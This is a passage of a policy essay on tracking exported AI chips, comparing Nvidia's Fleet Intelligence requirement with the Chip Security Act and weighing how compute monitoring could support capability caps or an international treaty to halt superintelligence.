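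Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips. BIS would be able to audit the results. Nvidia also said it would hire a chief compliance officer from outside the company, who would report to both Huang and the board, and appoint a vice president for intelligence and national security work.

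According to IANS, Huang said Nvidia was expanding its safeguards "while working with Congress and the Administration". The company said it was confident that Congress would set appropriate limits on the types and number of chips it could export to countries of concern. This falls short of endorsing a tracking law, because limiting sales to China is different from requiring checks on chips in Malaysia.

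Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He apologised for falling short of the company's standards and said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He also denied sharing sensitive information. Mollman and Feldman report that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

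His admission refuted the argument that there was nothing for tracking to find. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the AI Overwatch Act, said the hearing had "made the case" for passing the chip bills immediately, and called it the most bipartisan hearing he had ever taken part in. Huang was due to answer more questions in private before the House Intelligence Committee on 10 December.

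### The mandate beside Nvidia's scheme

The table compares Huizenga's amendment with the requirement that Nvidia announced for neoclouds.

| | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Nvidia's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled data-centre chips abroad | Neoclouds outside the United States that use Nvidia chips |
| Method | Audits, company certificates, pings or another method that Commerce accepts | Fleet Intelligence |
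| Who holds the data | Commerce may keep a central record, and its rule would settle how companies share data | Nvidia's software collects the data |
| Who can audit | Commerce, in any manner it finds appropriate | BIS |
| What happens on a failed check | Possible duty to tell BIS, with export control penalties for breaking the rules | IANS reports no set consequence |
| Who can end it | Congress, or Commerce by issuing a waiver | Nvidia |

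Nvidia's scheme targets a type of customer that is sensible to start with. Software that had to account for every chip might have exposed Megaspeed's missing chips sooner, and the company would have found 50,000 chips that sent no data harder to explain than a gap in its paperwork.

But prosecutors allege that the conspirators also ordered servers for Megaspeed and its customers through other companies. A trading firm in Japan or Vietnam that claims to be buying for its own use is not a neocloud, so Nvidia's requirement would not obviously apply to it. The requirement also does not cover AMD's chips.

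The bill applies to the chip regardless of who buys it, which in theory closes many of these gaps. Smugglers would ignore the rule, as they ignore export controls now, but the bill would work through honest companies earlier in the supply chain, which would have to make sure a chip could be checked before they sold it. A reseller whose chips stopped responding a month after delivery would stand out, and BIS could warn every exporter about it, which Nvidia could not do with its internal "do not sell" list.

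Nvidia can act sooner, though, because it could start collecting data from neoclouds as soon as they installed the software, whereas Commerce might not finish its rule until the end of 2027. Nvidia can also threaten to stop supplying a customer that fails the checks, without having to prove anything in court. But it might be unwilling to cut off a customer worth billions of dollars, which is why CSET recommended an independent body.

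Commerce might eventually combine the two schemes by accepting Fleet Intelligence as proof of compliance. The bill allows pings through a "trusted" landmark server, so Commerce would have to decide whether a server that Nvidia controls qualifies. If it does, Nvidia's head start could shape the rule, and smaller chip designers might have to match a system built around Nvidia's products. If Commerce requires an independent server, Nvidia could still provide the software on the chip while someone else timed the replies.

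Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further than either scheme by requiring licences to operate advanced chips. If it applied inside the United States, the government could refuse compute to American companies as well as foreign ones. Licensing would not itself be a capability cap, but unlike the Chip Security Act, it would give officials a way to enforce one.

### Would tracking drive buyers to Chinese chips?

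The most serious commercial objection to tracking is that foreign buyers will reject chips that Washington can track. They might turn to Huawei, which would earn more and improve its products faster. The United States would lose sales and influence, and would know less about where the world's compute is, since American officials can't check Chinese chips.

China's summons of Nvidia seems to support this. It came almost three months after Cotton introduced his bill and about a week after the AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks. In August Beijing began discouraging companies from buying the H20. No law required tracking at the time, so the proposals alone may have damaged trust in American chips.

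Beijing's suspicion also had some basis. As Transformer notes, Cotton's bill didn't require kill switches, but it did order a study of how to alter smuggled chips. Commerce might then have had to require the methods the study identified. Chinese officials who read the bill could reasonably conclude that Congress was considering remote control of Nvidia's products.

Still, the episode is poor evidence of what most buyers would do. Beijing had a strong reason to find fault with the H20 because it wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. It later held back the H200 as well. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, and smugglers had no trouble finding customers. The Chip Security Act mainly concerns buyers in places such as Malaysia, Thailand and the Gulf, whose governments are not trying to protect a domestic rival to Nvidia.

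Those buyers would also struggle to find enough Chinese chips. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei could replace only about 4 percent of Nvidia's output even if it sold nothing at home. The lost-sales objection is therefore stronger for the 2030s than for the next year or two, when most customers will have to either buy a tracked American chip or wait a long time.

Supporters of tracking reply that a ping reveals only a chip's rough location, not its exact address or the customer's data. This is a good answer to someone who fears that American officials will read a company's files, but it leaves out that the bill would also let Commerce record who uses each chip. A foreign government may also worry less about this year's location check than about what a later firmware update could add. That government would have to trust American companies and officials not to add a kill switch, and the clause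 in the bill gives it only limited reassurance.

The bill tries to deal with the problem partly by offering buyers the prospect of looser export controls. Commerce would have to advise Congress on whether to relax the controls for countries whose chips had security mechanisms. A Malaysian data centre might accept weekly pings if they meant it no longer needed a licence for each large order. Commerce's draft rule would also have to explain how the checks could work in countries that restrict sending data abroad.

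Commerce would assess the competitiveness of foreign chips every year. It could waive the tracking requirements only if it found that they placed an undue burden on American companies, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export control powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips that the rules didn't cover. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

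Nobody yet has the figures for such an analysis, because no large group of foreign customers has had to accept location checks. Nvidia's neocloud customers will be the first. If many of them refuse Fleet Intelligence and order from Huawei, the industry will have evidence that location checks drive customers to competitors.

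## Where the plans differ on keeping a lead and limiting capability

The Chip Security Act would not apply to chips inside the United States, so an American laboratory could train a model of any size without violating the Act. The other three plans would not make that illegal either, but they disagree about what a lead is for and how the competition with China should end.

| | Situational Awareness | Superintelligence Strategy | AI Action Plan | Chip Security Act (June 2026 text) |
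|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose chips are tracked | Nobody's | In principle every high-end chip, with China tracking its own | Advanced chips that might reach "countries of concern" | Exported data-centre chips |
| Who sees the data | Not addressed | Export officials such as BIS, and perhaps rival governments' inspectors | Not specified | Commerce, which may keep a central record |
| What a violation triggers | No chip rule to break | Fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments, and the chip may shut down | Not specified | Export control penalties, but the chip keeps working |
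| Is American use limited? | No, though Washington might choose to pause | Not by law, but rivals would threaten to sabotage a bid for superintelligence | No | No |
| End state | America reaches superintelligence first, then offers rivals a deal | A standoff, then slow development under joint supervision | American dominance in AI | American technology leadership |

The Action Plan and the Chip Security Act have the narrowest aims, and neither describes what should happen once the United States has secured its lead. Representative Bill Huizenga's June 2026 version of the bill would have the Commerce Department recommend checks that detect smuggling and ensure "the technology leadership of the United States".

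Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both expect the race to end in some kind of agreement. In Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, the United States wins first and then sets the terms. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want either side to win, and they expect threats of sabotage to produce a standoff, though not one that lasts for decades. Once AI had made countries richer and relations calmer, governments would jointly supervise a slow "intelligence recursion" of automated AI research and negotiate how to share the benefits.

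That last stage would need something like a capability cap, since somebody would have to stop a country from going faster than agreed. Superintelligence Strategy proposes two measures that could help, limiting networking through firmware and requiring permission before chips switch from running models to training them. It says both are meant to prevent growth in computing power "outside of established agreements", but it doesn't say what those agreements would allow.

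### From a location check to a cap

Suppose a company starts training a model more capable than any before it, using 10,000 H100s in a data centre near Dallas. The Chip Security Act doesn't require anyone to check where those chips are. If the data centre were in Malaysia, a landmark server could confirm every day that the chips were still there, but that wouldn't prevent the company from training the same model.

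To bring the Dallas data centre into the system, Congress would have to drop the exemption for American chips and make owners register the ones they already have. Officials would then know that the building held 10,000 H100s, enough for a large training run, but not whether one was under way.

Avellar and Grunewald treat this as a separate kind of check, which they call end-use verification. For cloud companies, they describe how to calculate the compute that each customer has used:

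compute used = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × active time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. At 40 percent utilisation, the 10,000 chips in Dallas would perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day. If the company couldn't measure utilisation directly, it could estimate it from its power consumption or the hours it billed customers.

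Avellar and Grunewald would have cloud companies report these totals twice a year. That may be often enough to find out whether a restricted customer has rented too much compute, but it is too slow to enforce a cap, because the Dallas data centre could finish a forbidden training run months before the next report. A customer could also divide its work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share information.

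The total number of operations doesn't show what they were for, either. At the same utilisation, chips perform about as many operations answering users' questions as they do training a model. Enforcing a cap on training therefore requires evidence of what the chips are running, which the company will want to keep secret. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect the code and commands on site and report only whether the company was complying. They call this speculative, and both governments would have to trust the AI inspector.

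Officials would also need a threshold and the power to enforce it. With a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the Dallas company would have to stop training after about three days, while a limit a hundred times higher would let it train for more than nine months. Congress could set such a limit on its own, but the limit would restrict only American developers. China would have no reason to follow a similar limit unless its inspectors could visit Dallas, and Washington would want the same access to data centres in China.

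Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared chips. A hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s would only slightly reduce the lead of a country with millions more chips than its rival, but it could break a cap of 10²⁴ operations in three days.

### A proposal to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty with all of these features. MIRI is the nonprofit that criticised Hendrycks's deterrence scheme. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council.

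The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train it again from scratch, although people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

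Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit on training compute. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, the 16 chips could do in less than seven months what would once have taken them five years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Otherwise, governments might eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

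In Dallas, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first. They would check whether the company was running existing models or training new ones, and whether any permitted training used only approved methods. Meanwhile, engineers would develop tamper-resistant chip features that could replace some inspections. Location checks alone would not be enough, because owners could refuse to install the firmware. To find hidden chips, governments would combine supply-chain records with intelligence, data on power use and reports from whistleblowers.

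Export controls would remain, but they would instead keep chips from countries outside the agreement, and China would help enforce them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty and that governments don't yet have the political will for it. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify that sacrifice, and that the United States can't get the same protection by pausing on its own. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

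The research ban looks like the weakest part. Scher and colleagues think it is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them. But the treaty would leave existing models running, and if those models could do much of the research themselves, watching people would not be enough. Scher and colleagues say governments would then also have to control how people used the models, which would be more invasive. That is their main reason for wanting to stop early.

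### Whether export tracking helps an agreement

Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a trial for later agreements, which they think may become necessary as AI systems grow more capable. They point out that smuggled chips make an agreement harder to verify, since officials can't easily trace or recover them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also supports tags that let governments track where chips are and how people use them. The essay calls these "a key technology for monitoring any future international pause" and adds that they would make smuggling much easier to stop.

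Some of the methods would also work well under a treaty. An inspector who has learned to spot a replica server in Malaysia could spot one in Texas, and auditors accredited for export checks could learn to work for a treaty body. Trust is a bigger obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on the honesty of the exporter or the chip's owner. BIS can accept this because it can refuse to license more chips for a buyer it suspects. Under a treaty, the owner might be the Chinese or American government, and the other side would have no comparable way to punish it.

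People who oppose government control of AI have reason to distrust a tool that could enforce a pause. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "hands-off" camp that rejects export controls on chips because it thinks they would concentrate power and make a world government possible. They consider the camp's strategy incoherent, so their account may be unsympathetic. In *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects more specifically to the original bill's study of workload verification and kill switches. Its main concern is that such features would make chips easier to attack, but a government would also need these features to control how people use the chips.

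Supporters reply in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids kill switches, but this overstates what the clause does. A better reply is that the June text exempts every chip in the United States and no longer mentions checking what chips compute. The bill is therefore a poor tool for controlling the Dallas company, though a later Congress could remove the exemption. Representative Bill Foster's plan to require licences for operating advanced chips suggests that worrying about later laws is reasonable.

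Scher and colleagues face the objection more directly, because their treaty would monitor American companies and researchers. They concede that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people with little public oversight. They also point out that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. The comparison will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

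A system built to deny China chips could also make Beijing less willing to accept inspections. Transformer linked Chinese suspicion of Nvidia's chips to the Chip Security Act. That suspicion was about buying chips, not a treaty, but Chinese negotiators might well distrust a location check they first knew as a way to enforce American export controls.

If a treaty required China to declare all its chips, the full list would include perhaps hundreds of thousands of smuggled ones. American prosecutors could use the serial numbers to identify the resellers who supplied them. China would therefore have good reason to leave those chips off the list, and the United States would then suspect it of hiding a secret project. An agreement might need an amnesty for chips already in China, which Congress would find hard to accept after years of smuggling prosecutions.

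Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, whatever happens with export controls. They propose letting each country verify compliance independently. Hendrycks and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that if the United States begins to treat chips like fissile material, China may do the same out of self-preservation.

Whether denying China chips helps or hurts the chances of an agreement depends largely on why China would sign one. Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to negotiate because it knows it has lost, so withholding chips brings the deal closer. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to sign because they fear losing control of AI. In that case, withholding chips does little to persuade China and may make inspections harder to negotiate, though it could still be useful if it delayed dangerous systems long enough for the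 two governments to agree.

### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use part of its lead to work on safety. That may require a long lead, but a government two years ahead could instead use the time to extend its lead to three years.

Ordinary safety measures would shorten the lead very little. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety laws under discussion in 2025 would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a large model, and that later requirements for outside audits and chip location checks might add another 1 percent. If America could otherwise train a model ten times the size of China's best, these costs would reduce the ratio to about 9.8. The essay treats a tenfold advantage in compute as worth one to two years, so on that scale the loss is three to six days. The cost estimate rests on informal conversations and could easily be too low, but even a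 10 percent increase would shorten the lead by only about two to five weeks.

A six-month pause would use a quarter to a half of the same one-to-two-year advantage. Careful work during an intelligence recursion could take longer. Hendrycks and colleagues note that thorough human review would limit AI researchers to roughly human speed, and that tests of safeguards use compute that could otherwise make the models stronger. Aschenbrenner wants a lead to make room for these precautions, which a government in a hurry would be most tempted to skip.

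Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10 percent of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. They contrast this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Their plan relies on deterrence, rather than an American lead, to provide time for safety work.

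Neither the Action Plan nor the Chip Security Act would require developers to slow down. If either plan lengthened the American lead, companies would decide what to do with the extra time, and a company that paused could lose its customers to an American competitor that didn't.

Washington has also shown that it will trade some of its lead for money. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 with no smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. Large direct sales could cut the advantage to about two to one. The administration later allowed H200 sales anyway. The essay accuses industry leaders of invoking the race with China to resist regulation and then selling China their best technology. A government worried about losing a few days to safety rules should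 have worried far more about those sales.

A promise to use the lead for safety would be more believable if somebody could check it. Suppose Congress required the Dallas company to use 3,000 of its 10,000 chips for safety research during an intelligence explosion. A location check would show only that the chips were in Dallas. An auditor would need records of what the chips were running and would have to decide which experiments counted as safety research. That decision often takes judgement, because work that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable.
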